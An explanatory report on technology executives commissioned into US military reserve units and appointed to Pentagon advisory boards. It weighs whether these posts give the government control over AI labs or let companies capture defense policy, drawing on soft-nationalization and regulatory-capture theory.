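# AI Executives in Military and Defense Advisory Posts: Government Control of the Labs or Company Capture of Government?

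## The posts, who holds them, and what "capture" means

The US military has taken advice from businesspeople for generations, mostly through panels of civilians who meet a few times a year. But in June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives directly as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, a rank that career officers usually reach after more than fifteen years. It let them keep their civilian jobs. Three more followed a year later. Over the same period the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) merged two of its advisory boards into one and appointed new members. It also asked Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, to help lead a study of future warfare.

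Critics and defenders interpret these appointments in nearly opposite ways. Some think the state is bringing private AI companies under its direction without buying them. Others think the companies are gaining inside influence over what the Pentagon believes it needs and whom it pays. Both groups are mainly concerned with the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI arm, formerly xAI. Few of the new post holders actually work for a frontier lab.

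### Detachment 201

Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, is an Army Reserve unit for senior technology executives. When it launched the unit, the Army described the members as part-time senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects", and said it hoped their example would attract other technologists who did not want to give up their careers (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). The first four officers took the oath on 13 June 2025. The next three took it on 10 June 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026).

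| Officer | Commissioned | Position at the time | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same (June 2026) |
| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same (June 2026) |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Founder, Warp Sciences (October 2026) |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly chief research officer, OpenAI | Founder, Arda (October 2026) |
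| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | Same (June 2026) |
| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | Same (June 2026) |
| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research and former vice president at Reddit; no current employer given | None given |

Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software, much of it to the military. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Sutter Hill, a venture capital firm, was an early investor in the chipmaker Nvidia.

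The two officers with an OpenAI background have both left the company. Weil moved from OpenAI's product side to its science project, and on 17 April 2026 he announced his departure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). In July he joined the board of Stoke Space, a Seattle firm that builds reusable rockets and hopes to compete with SpaceX. He and his wife had invested in it early through their own fund, according to Financial Express' *Former OpenAI executive joins $1.34 bn ‘SpaceX competitor’ Sam Altman wanted* (2026). In October he launched Warp Sciences, which *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as an automated laboratory for a step in drug development that American firms have long sent to China.

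McGrew's case is a little different because he had left OpenAI in 2024 and was only advising another AI start-up when the Army commissioned him. He now runs Arda, which makes AI software for factories. The News International's *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing* puts its funding at $230 million and its valuation at $1.5 billion, and reports that the weapons maker Anduril already uses the product. McGrew says Arda helps engineers set up assembly lines for new designs faster, and UA.News' *Arda startup raises $230 million at a $1.5 billion valuation* gives weapons and drones as examples. In about sixteen months, this Army adviser has gone from advising an AI start-up to running a company that supplies a weapons maker.

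Moves like these are likely to recur, because the commission lasts longer than most technology jobs. The three officers commissioned in 2026 signed eight-year Reserve contracts, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). If the first four signed on the same terms, their commitments run to 2033, even if they change employers.

Each officer must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, which comes to at least 896 hours over the whole contract. The officers serve in the cyber branch as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army attaches to an active-duty organization instead of a unit that drills together. They must pass annual fitness tests, qualify with a weapon and complete the Direct Commission Course, which they may take partly online and partly at Fort Benning, Georgia, instead of in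 the usual six-week format.

The officers go through a legal review and ethics training and file financial disclosure forms before the Army gives them work. The Army was still reviewing the three newcomers' forms when it commissioned them in June 2026, and an Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that it had not yet assigned them to projects because of that review.

Candidates need at least ten years' experience, a job at or near the top of a company and a record of making organizations grow. The Army has also cut the time it takes to join from more than 18 months to about six. It runs a parallel scheme for younger technologists with three to five years in the industry, who enter as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units or on command staffs. That scheme looks like ordinary recruitment for scarce skills. Detachment 201's members, by contrast, are lieutenant colonels with no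 soldiers to command, who spend those 112 hours advising senior Army leaders on subjects that have so far included munitions supply and counter-drone strategy.

### The Navy's version

The Navy opened a program two days after the Army's second ceremony. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Calls on Tech Experts and Innovators to Advise Modernization Initiatives* (2026) invites senior engineers, software architects and early start-up employees to apply for direct commissions in the Navy Innovation Unit, a Reserve unit whose members keep their civilian careers. Breaking Defense reports that the Marine Corps has a similar initiative.

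Officers in the Navy's tech unit will work remotely on flexible schedules around their day jobs, testing prototypes in small teams, serving as experts on particular technologies and explaining technical trends to senior leaders, according to Task & Purpose's *New officers in Navy tech unit*. They must hold a top-level security clearance or be eligible for one. Experience in venture capital or defense acquisition can also qualify a candidate, so the unit is open to people with expertise in financing or selling to the military. Officers' ranks can range from ensign, the lowest officer grade, to captain, which regular officers typically reach after close to twenty years. All attend a five-week officer school in Rhode Island.

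By early November 2026, Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy in charge of personnel and the Reserve, had said that the unit would pair 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 newcomers, all "founders and CEOs", who would enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders. About 300 people applied for the 10 places (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). Kohlmann wants people who can move in and out of government while keeping their place in the private sector.

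Nobody has published the names of the ten, so it is too early to tell which companies they come from. It is also unclear whether they will file financial disclosures as the Army's officers do. Task & Purpose asked the Navy in June and got no answer.

### Seats on advisory panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law, governs most panels on which outsiders advise the government. It requires a written charter, balanced membership, open records and, with exceptions, open meetings. An advisory seat does not involve an oath of obedience, a uniform or an eight-year contract.

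The Pentagon's main technology panel is the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created it on 29 January 2026 by merging two older boards (Department of War, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, mostly wrote reports on particular technical problems. The Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, brought in business figures such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michael Bloomberg, the financier and politician.

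Outside advice can become Pentagon policy, but it may not last. The Defense Innovation Board wrote a set of ethics principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them, as Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* points out. The strategy instead instructs officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

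The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, filed on 25 February 2026, sets out the new board's rules. The board may have up to 40 members and expects to meet about four times a year. Members serve terms of one to four years, which the Pentagon must renew annually. Those from outside the government become special government employees, who work for the government for at most 130 days a year, often alongside a private job. Most conflict-of-interest law still applies to them. They receive travel costs but no pay. Each member is supposed to exercise personal judgment, so an executive on the board does not formally represent a company.

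Officials control the board's agenda. The board works only on written tasks from the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, and a government officer must attend every meeting and approve what the members discuss. The charter forbids advice on individual purchases but lists "acquisition processes" among the board's subjects, so members can still advise on how the Pentagon buys.

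By 27 May 2026 the Pentagon had appointed 33 people to the board. The Department of War published their names but not their employers. Going by titles, the board leans toward scientists and former officers: fifteen members have doctorates and eight have retired military ranks, with some overlap. RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* highlights Christopher Miller, a former acting defense secretary; Steven Walker, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA; and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital who has invested in AI and space companies. RedState is a conservative opinion site, and the article plainly approves of the appointments. Defense One mentions private-sector experts in "advanced neural networks" without naming them. None of these sources identifies a current employee of a frontier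 lab on the board.

The board's first assignments also had little to do with buying AI. Congress asked whether to reclassify military test facilities on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the board, chaired by Mitch Nikolich, considered the question in a classified session on 12 May (Federal Register, 2026). Another assignment concerned how the Pentagon builds and secures its software.

A separate panel, the Defense Policy Board, advises on strategy. Hegseth announced fifteen members around the start of July 2026, with the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair. sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026) lists Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the members.

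Project Meridian is a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Its leaders are Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, helps run it. Demarest (2026) reports in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that Hegseth wants the group to identify the weapons and capabilities the military will need over the coming decades, not to write new policy documents. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the findings are due on 28 January 2027, partly in public and partly in a classified report. The project has already drawn a lawsuit.

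### Which of them work for a frontier lab

Musk runs SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, so he is the only person in any of these posts who currently heads a frontier lab. Weil was working for one when he was commissioned and left in April 2026. McGrew had already left one when the Army took him on. Detachment 201, the unit most people picture when they hear of AI executives in uniform, therefore has no officer who currently works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or SpaceX.

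Whether Bosworth counts as a frontier lab executive is arguable. Meta trains general-purpose models and has a division called Superintelligence Labs, but lists of the frontier labs often leave it out. If Meta counts, one frontier lab has had an executive in the unit from the beginning.

The others are suppliers and investors. Sankar's company, Palantir, largely builds software around models that other companies train. Luckey's company sells the military jammers, interceptors and autonomous aircraft. Knecht's company provides internet infrastructure and is neither a frontier lab nor a traditional defense contractor. Pullara, Maguire and Andreessen are venture capitalists. An investor's interest is harder to identify than an employee's, since a fund with stakes in several suppliers can gain when the Pentagon favors any of them.

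The government could gain control of the labs through these posts only if some of the people in them work for a lab. On the public record, the labs that meet this condition are OpenAI, for ten months; SpaceX, since the end of September 2026; and Meta, if one includes it. The claim that companies influence the Pentagon applies to far more firms, because any that sells to the military, or hopes to, could benefit. None of the people in these posts whose employers are public works for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

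### Capture, state capture and soft nationalization

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His examples included state limits on the weight of trucks, which he thought reflected the relative strength of railroads and truckers, and licensing rules that protected people already in an occupation. Later scholars have been stricter about when the word applies. In their 2014 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest and toward its own.

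The Pentagon is more a customer of AI companies than their regulator, so the risk takes a different form. Before buying a system, the Pentagon writes a requirement, a formal statement of what the system must do, and the wording largely determines which companies can win. An adviser who shapes that wording can help a company a good deal without handling any contract. The broader term for this is *company capture of government*, in which a company or industry steers public decisions toward its own interest and away from the public's.

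Political scientists use "state capture" for something more extreme. The classic treatment is "Seize the State, Seize the Day", a 2000 World Bank paper by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann. It uses a 1999 survey of firms in the formerly communist economies of eastern Europe and central Asia, and separates three things that people tend to lump together as corruption. Firms engage in state capture when they shape laws and rules by making private payments to officials, and in influence when they do so without paying. Administrative corruption is bribery over how officials apply existing rules.

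Under this scheme, a reserve commission or an unpaid advisory seat counts as influence, unless somebody also paid an official. Influence can still do harm. Hellman and colleagues found that it went mainly to large, established firms with formal ties to the state, and that these firms had more secure property rights and grew faster. Their evidence shows that firms can gain from access without committing a crime, but it comes from countries with weak courts and newly privatized industries, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in the United States.

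Control in the other direction is usually called soft nationalization. Unlike outright nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, soft nationalization leaves the shareholders in place while the government gradually gains control of private labs through means such as contract terms, security rules, licensing, and threats to shut a company out of government business. Giving an executive a post might be one of these means. *Government control of the labs* refers to the result, the state's ability to make a private lab do what it would otherwise refuse.

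Some people call this result "state capture of labs", but the phrase is best avoided. In political science, "state capture" means capture of the state, so a reader who knows that literature will take the phrase to mean that the labs have captured the state, when the speaker means the reverse.

### A test for both claims

Either claim requires that the post led one party to benefit the other in a way it otherwise would not have. A meeting or a friendly remark is not enough, and neither is a contract the company would have won anyway.

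Suppose a lab's terms of service forbid the military to use its model to choose targets. The Army commissions one of the lab's executives, and six months later the lab drops the ban. The government has benefited, which fits government control of the lab, but the commission may not have caused the change. If two rival labs with no commissioned executives dropped similar bans in the same months because the Pentagon required bidders to do so, then the contract terms caused the change. The case for control through the commission would be much stronger if the rivals had kept their bans, or if the lab's internal messages showed the executive arguing for the change after a commander's request.

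Suppose an adviser's company makes a drone with an unusually long range. The adviser sits on a panel that recommends a minimum range only that drone can meet, and the Pentagon makes that figure a requirement. If officials had drafted a lower figure before the panel met, and no field commander had asked for more, those facts support a claim of capture. If the higher figure was already in the draft, the adviser still benefits, but not because of the seat on the panel.

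The test is also only a minimum, so a case can meet it without being capture. If the longer range saves pilots' lives and is worth the price, the public got what it needed, even though the adviser changed what the Pentagon did and the company profited. Calling that capture would stretch the word. An executive's advice can also change what the Army does without benefiting the executive's employer. In that case the Army has received advice, good or bad, from someone with nothing to gain.

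Weil's case shows how an official's post and a benefit to his company can coincide without evidence that one led to the other. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the Chinese company WuXi AppTec on its list of firms with ties to China's military, though a judge blocked the listing in August. WuXi does the kind of drug chemistry that Warp Sciences, the new company founded by Weil, an Army Reserve officer, wants to bring to the United States, so Warp stood to gain from the listing. Stanciuc, who reports both facts, gives no sign that Weil had any part in the listing, and Washington had been growing wary of Chinese drug suppliers for other reasons. There is no evidence that the Pentagon acted because of Weil's post. That part of the test is usually the hardest to meet, since the drafts and messages that could settle it rarely become public.

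## The case that the government is gaining control of the labs

Most people who think Washington is gaining control of the AI companies rely on the soft nationalization thesis, which took shape in 2024, before the Army created Detachment 201. The thesis concerns much stronger tools than a reserve commission. AI executives' military and advisory posts are a possible addition to those tools, so the thesis could be right even if the posts have no effect.

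### The soft nationalization thesis

For decades the US government has treated technological superiority as necessary for national security. American companies lead in AI, and AI is likely to matter a great deal in war. Proponents of the thesis conclude that the government will want more say over the labs as their models improve, and that it can get this without buying any of them. They predict this but do not recommend it. They list thirteen sets of policy tools, which fall into four groups.

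| Group | Milder tools | Stronger tools | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring, government liaisons inside labs, one-off contracts | Government seats on boards, government choice of executives, a single national AI agency | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants; Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs, checks on customers | Licenses, advance approval of training runs, bans on some research | Federal drug approval |
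| Security | Staff clearances, cybersecurity audits | Classified research, travel limits, government employment of key researchers | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
| Ownership | Minority stakes, special taxes | Shares with a veto, majority ownership, full purchase | General Motors in 2009; Conrail in 1976 |

Proponents expect the government to add tools for controlling the labs each time a new security worry arises. Officials would choose a combination strong enough to address the worry but mild enough to get past the courts, Congress and the industry. In one invented scenario, set in 2029, US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight without human operators. Washington responds by making the labs do more military work, requiring clearances for key researchers, limiting what they can share abroad, putting its own representatives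 on the labs' boards and issuing permits for the best chips.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that controls accumulate through a less orderly process. Officials and labs make hurried decisions and often partly reverse them, but "something usually sticks".

Outright nationalization is the last resort because it is the most difficult option. Some frontier labs belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other products depend on the labs' models. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, Wong and Shroff's 2026 report for The Atlantic, notes another obstacle: the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Officials have little reason to nationalize a lab if less drastic tools give them what they want. Proponents can still imagine a takeover, for example if a small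 biotech company's AI made it easy to design extremely lethal viruses.

The weakest part of the thesis is calling government influence over the labs a form of nationalization. Many American industries, including airlines, have inspections, reporting rules and government customers without being called half nationalized. Proponents have conceded that many of the tools, especially monitoring and oversight, would not deserve the label by themselves. That concession matters for the advisory posts because an unpaid seat or a part-time commission is milder than most of these tools.

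Two of the listed tools resemble the advisory posts. With the first, the government places advisers in a lab's leadership or makes the lab consult security panels such as the Defense Science Board, a predecessor of the Pentagon's current technology board. With the second, the government employs key people from the labs, by conscription if necessary. Detachment 201 reverses the first arrangement, since the executive goes to the Pentagon. It is a form of government employment, like the second, but it is part-time and voluntary.

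### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the debate in 2026

The thesis was partly a reply to a more dramatic prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", part IV of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He also predicted that the government would seem complacent until it suddenly acted, as it had with Covid in March 2020.

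Even Aschenbrenner's forecast did not require the government to seize the labs. He thought their relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Proponents of soft nationalization expect something similar, differing mainly on speed. The idea also spread beyond Silicon Valley. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

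*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. His forecasts about computing and electricity had mostly held up, but his political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated the trillions, and controls on chip exports had loosened rather than tightened as he expected. However, military contracting had grown, and Anthropic's Claude had become the first AI model cleared for classified networks. The 2027–28 deadline has not passed, but so far the gradual version of the prediction has been more accurate.

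The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) concludes that soft nationalization "is already underway". It predicts that the government will first gain visibility into the labs through reporting rules and tests of new models, then a say over releases, such as who may use a powerful model. The labs' work would then become part of the government's own through classified projects, dependence on defense contracts and priority access to chips. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous model that officials learned about too late.

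Good evidence supports the early part of this sequence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A June 2026 order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for government access to models before their release.

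The strongest evidence of control in 2026 came from a dispute over a release. The government believed it had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and temporarily restricted access to the model. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify that. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend AI developers' main products with little warning. The episode fits the definition of government control because a lab accepted something it opposed. But Anthropic has no known executive in any of the military posts, so the episode is not evidence that the posts contribute to that control.

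The debate has also moved on to ownership. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization begins with steps such as equity stakes and procurement dependence, and so "has already begun". Kalash cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would go much further, taking half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax and giving the public voting rights and board seats, according to Fortune (2026). Others want full public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for a government takeover of the two companies if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the industry and opposes rescuing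 its owners.

Some of this might suit the companies, and a stake that a lab asks for is not evidence of government control. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Karp is not neutral, since Palantir competes for the same government's money. But Kalash, who favors a limited public stake, also thinks such a stake could give the companies political cover.

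### How a post could add to government control

A defender of this view could argue that an advisory post helps the government in several ways. Writers on the subject support only some of these arguments, and most of their support concerns tools other than advisory posts.

SETA's *Silicon Valley’s ’silent patriotism’*, a July 2025 commentary, overstates the case when it argues that Detachment 201 "effectively brings Silicon Valley into the chain of command", since the Army commissioned four people and none of their companies. The oath officers take, which Just Security reproduces, commits them to support the Constitution and carry out the duties of the office. It does not mention an employer, and the officer swears to accept the obligation "freely". The duty to obey orders comes from military law, and whether that law could cover decisions at a civilian job is a separate question.

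The better version of the argument is about divided loyalty. When the first four officers joined, OpenAI prohibited the use of its models to develop weapons, while the Army wanted its new officers to help make the force more lethal. WIRED's *What Big Tech’s Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025) asks whom such officers would serve when they set company policy. Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, replied that his service was a personal matter and that the military has many uses for AI that do not involve killing.

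Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon official who conceived the program, thought that the officers' wider perspective would be a plus when they decided the direction of AI at their companies. This is the closest anyone responsible for the program has come to saying that it might influence the labs. But Parmeter was answering a question about conflicting loyalties, and hoping that executives will see the military's point of view is not the same as being able to tell them what to do.

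The argument that clearances give the government control over commissioned executives is mostly inference. Proponents of soft nationalization cite clearances because they allow background checks, limits on what people share and continued monitoring. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to suggest that the government could require clearances for certain AI work and exempt companies it prefers. Neither argument is about commissioned executives. Applying them to executives assumes that someone who needs a clearance for military work will avoid offending the government that can withdraw it.

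That could matter to someone who hopes to build a career around defense. It probably matters less to Andrew Bosworth, who could lose a clearance and still be Meta's chief technology officer. Shyam Sankar's company, Palantir, already depends on government work, so his commission adds little to the government's hold over the company. The argument may be stronger for the Navy's new unit because it requires a clearance.

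A post might also help the state learn what a lab can do. Here too the existing arguments are about other tools, such as mandatory reports and government liaisons inside companies. Officials will usually learn more about a model's abilities from evaluations than from talking to an adviser. Yet jhallard points out that officials can measure benchmark scores and compliance but struggle to see which lab is likely to be ahead in six months, or how fast a research team is moving. An executive would know some of that, but it is doubtful they would tell the Army, since companies normally expect senior staff to keep such things confidential. WIRED instead expects employers to benefit from what the officers learn inside the military.

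Nobody in this literature spells out the argument from reputation, which is roughly that a company will find it harder to refuse military work on principle once a senior executive has taken a public military role. This is because staff who strongly object may leave, and customers and politicians will see a refusal as a reversal. But Weil's commission came at about the same time as OpenAI's $200 million defense contract. The contract committed the company in a way that his reserve service did not, and it would have made a later refusal awkward even if he had never joined.

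The idea that rewarding willing companies isolates unwilling ones has more support. jhallard argues that when a government rewards compliance and punishes resistance, labs compete to be the most workable partner, and their safety norms bend toward what the administration wants to hear. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this somewhat plausible. Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military use. Commissions for executives could be another reward for willing companies.

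But the quarrel was over contract terms. Google DeepMind has no known executive in these posts either, so a lab's absence from them is weak evidence that it has fallen out of favor. The punishment also did not fully isolate Anthropic. The Cairo Review cites reports that by June the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that needs the best model may have to deal with a company the president has denounced.

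### Volunteers with nine hours a month

Detachment 201 is hard to see as an instrument of state control, given its origins. Parmeter worked out the plan with Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, after they met at a conference in early 2024. Sankar then recruited the other three officers, and Parmeter defended the closed selection by saying the program was a pilot. If the Pentagon had wanted control over the frontier labs, it is strange that it let a contractor's executive choose the officers, and that only Weil clearly worked for such a lab.

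Some volunteers may have felt that refusing was risky. Karp warned in 2026 that tech companies that reject the military while eliminating white-collar jobs will bring about nationalization, and Elon Musk called this a "good point", according to Futurism. But those remarks and the dispute with Anthropic came months after the first commissions, so such a threat might have influenced people who joined later, such as Musk, but it cannot explain why the first four signed up.

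The time commitment is also small. An officer's minimum service averages a little over nine hours a month, which adds up to less than half a year of full-time work over a whole contract. A company's investors, customers and staff have far more contact with its executives than the Army does.

A defender can reply that control does not require many hours or any orders, because it can work through selection and habit. A company that depends on the Pentagon may promote the executive who gets along with generals over the one who keeps raising objections, and the objector may eventually leave. After several years of helping the Army, an officer might treat a new military request as an engineering task and never ask whether the company should accept it. The military would then get what it wanted without giving an order that a journalist or a court could find.

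This is plausible, and jhallard describes something like it among companies competing for government favor. But it is a conjecture when applied to individual executives, and it is hard to test because executives who already agreed with the military would behave the same way. The evidence suggests many of them did. Weil told WIRED that joining would probably have gotten him "canceled" ten years earlier, and he welcomed the change. Facebook pushed out Palmer Luckey after his support for Donald Trump became an embarrassment, but by May 2025 the company, now Meta, had announced a deal with Luckey's weapons maker, Anduril, to pursue military contracts. Bosworth took the oath the following month. Silicon Valley's attitude had changed before the Army handed out any commissions, so the commissions look more like a result of that change than a cause.

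The posts could become more useful to the government if AI takes over more of the work inside the labs. jhallard argues that coercion often backfires now because a frontier lab depends on perhaps 200 researchers, who can quit and take with them much of what the government wanted. If research becomes largely automated, a lab might depend on 15 executives instead, and governments have long experience of pressuring executives. A friendly relationship with one of the 15 would then help the government a good deal, but only if that executive, unlike Weil, stayed at the lab.

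## The case that companies are capturing defense policy

Executives and military leaders who work together can change each other's minds, but many critics expect the Pentagon to change more than the companies do. They draw on a theory that economists developed by studying oil, airlines and trucking, where companies often benefited from rules that officials adopted in the public's name.

### How an industry wins over officials

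In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asks what industries would do if they could use the state's power to compel people, which companies lack. He lists four benefits they may seek: money, barriers to new rivals, fixed prices, and policies that hold back substitutes for their product or promote things people use alongside it. Butter producers, for example, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer favorable rules to cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it.

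One of Stigler's examples concerned national defense. The government justified its quotas on imported oil by the need for a domestic supply in wartime, and the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

The public rarely stops such policies because voters cannot hold a referendum on every quota. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and a few companies with a lot at stake can organize to influence those representatives, while each voter loses too little to bother. Similarly, a requirement for a new weapon can be worth billions of dollars to its manufacturer and cost each taxpayer a few dollars.

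Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture." But his followers found capture in one industry after another, and Carpenter and Moss think, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), that they made the charge too easy to prove. Stigler inferred a policy's purpose from who benefited, but every policy benefits someone, so anyone using his method can find a group that a policy was supposedly meant to serve.

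Scholars also rely heavily on an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' outlook. Carpenter and Moss note that Olney was only making a prediction and had an interest in the matter. They compare such evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered, which would make the son a suspect but should not be enough for a jury to convict him.

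They want anyone who alleges capture to give evidence of a deliberate push by the industry, show that the push probably caused a good part of the change in policy, and defend an account of the public interest that others could disprove. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In *weak capture*, an industry reduces the public benefit of a policy without eliminating it. A defense panel could be weakly captured if its advice favored its members' products but the Pentagon still bought better weapons than it would have without the panel.

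The law professor James Kwak has a theory that seems to fit the posts better. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) is about bank regulators who kept adopting policies that banks favored in the two decades before the 2008 crash. Some may have hoped for jobs in banking, but many seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the country. Kwak calls it *cultural capture* when officials adopt an industry's outlook without a bribe or a deal. He thinks it works through identity, status and relationships, because officials tend to trust people they regard as their own kind, follow people they look up to, and avoid disappointing people they see often.

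Kwak supports this with experiments from psychology and economics. Swiss army officer trainees assigned to platoons at random trusted members of their own platoon more than trainees from other platoons. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when a productive colleague could see them, but only if the two often shared shifts. Kwak also tells of a bank regulator who said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the regulator for a visitor from the new consumer protection agency.

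Executives in Detachment 201 have several advantages: they wear the Army's uniform, have succeeded in a field that many officers do not know well, and can meet the same leaders repeatedly over several years. Defense companies have long gained similar access by hiring recently retired officers. Fernando Puell de la Villa, a Spanish military historian, told El País in *Destacamento 201* that the Army now seems to be doing the reverse.

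Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complicated and an agency has little capacity to examine it, which describes much of military AI. But executives who put on a uniform may not become insiders quickly. El País reported that Weil and McGrew forgot to salute General Randy George when he congratulated them on taking the oath.

Nobody has measured cultural capture among generals, and doing so would be hard. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social lives hardly exist. In the *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) had already found it difficult to tell cultural capture from ordinary ideology. A general who admires Palantir's software might have absorbed the company's outlook, or might have used the software and liked it.

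### Deciding what future wars will need

The most familiar kind of favoritism is a rigged bid. Senator Warren's office published a letter to Troy Meink about a Reuters report that he had changed a contract solicitation at the last minute in a way that favored SpaceX, while he was at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The allegation concerns one contract, and an investigator can check it by comparing drafts of the solicitation.

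An adviser can help a company much earlier in the process. Suppose a panel concludes that swarms of cheap drones will decide the next war. The Army will want drones, software to coordinate them and satellites to keep them in contact, and it may decide that it needs fewer tanks. Even if officials ran every competition fairly, the firms that sell drones, software and satellites would be better off. A firm with an adviser on the panel could gain from the bigger market even if the adviser never mentioned its products and the firm didn't win most of the contracts.

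In WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), an NPR story, a former senior Pentagon official applies this argument to Project Meridian. Musk and Luckey could recommend more of the drones and space systems their companies build and fewer tanks, which their companies don't build. Like Stigler's butter and bread producers, they also have complementary interests, because a military that buys more of Anduril's drones will probably need more of the satellite communications SpaceX sells.

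In the memo that created Project Meridian, which Truthout quotes, Hegseth invites this kind of advice by asking the group for ways "to start developing, testing and fielding" the weapons it picks out. He also tells the Joint Staff and the services to hand over their research and plans, which might let Musk and Luckey learn before their competitors what the military expects to buy. The Pentagon says that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, is responsible for the analysis and will apply safeguards on conflicts of interest and information.

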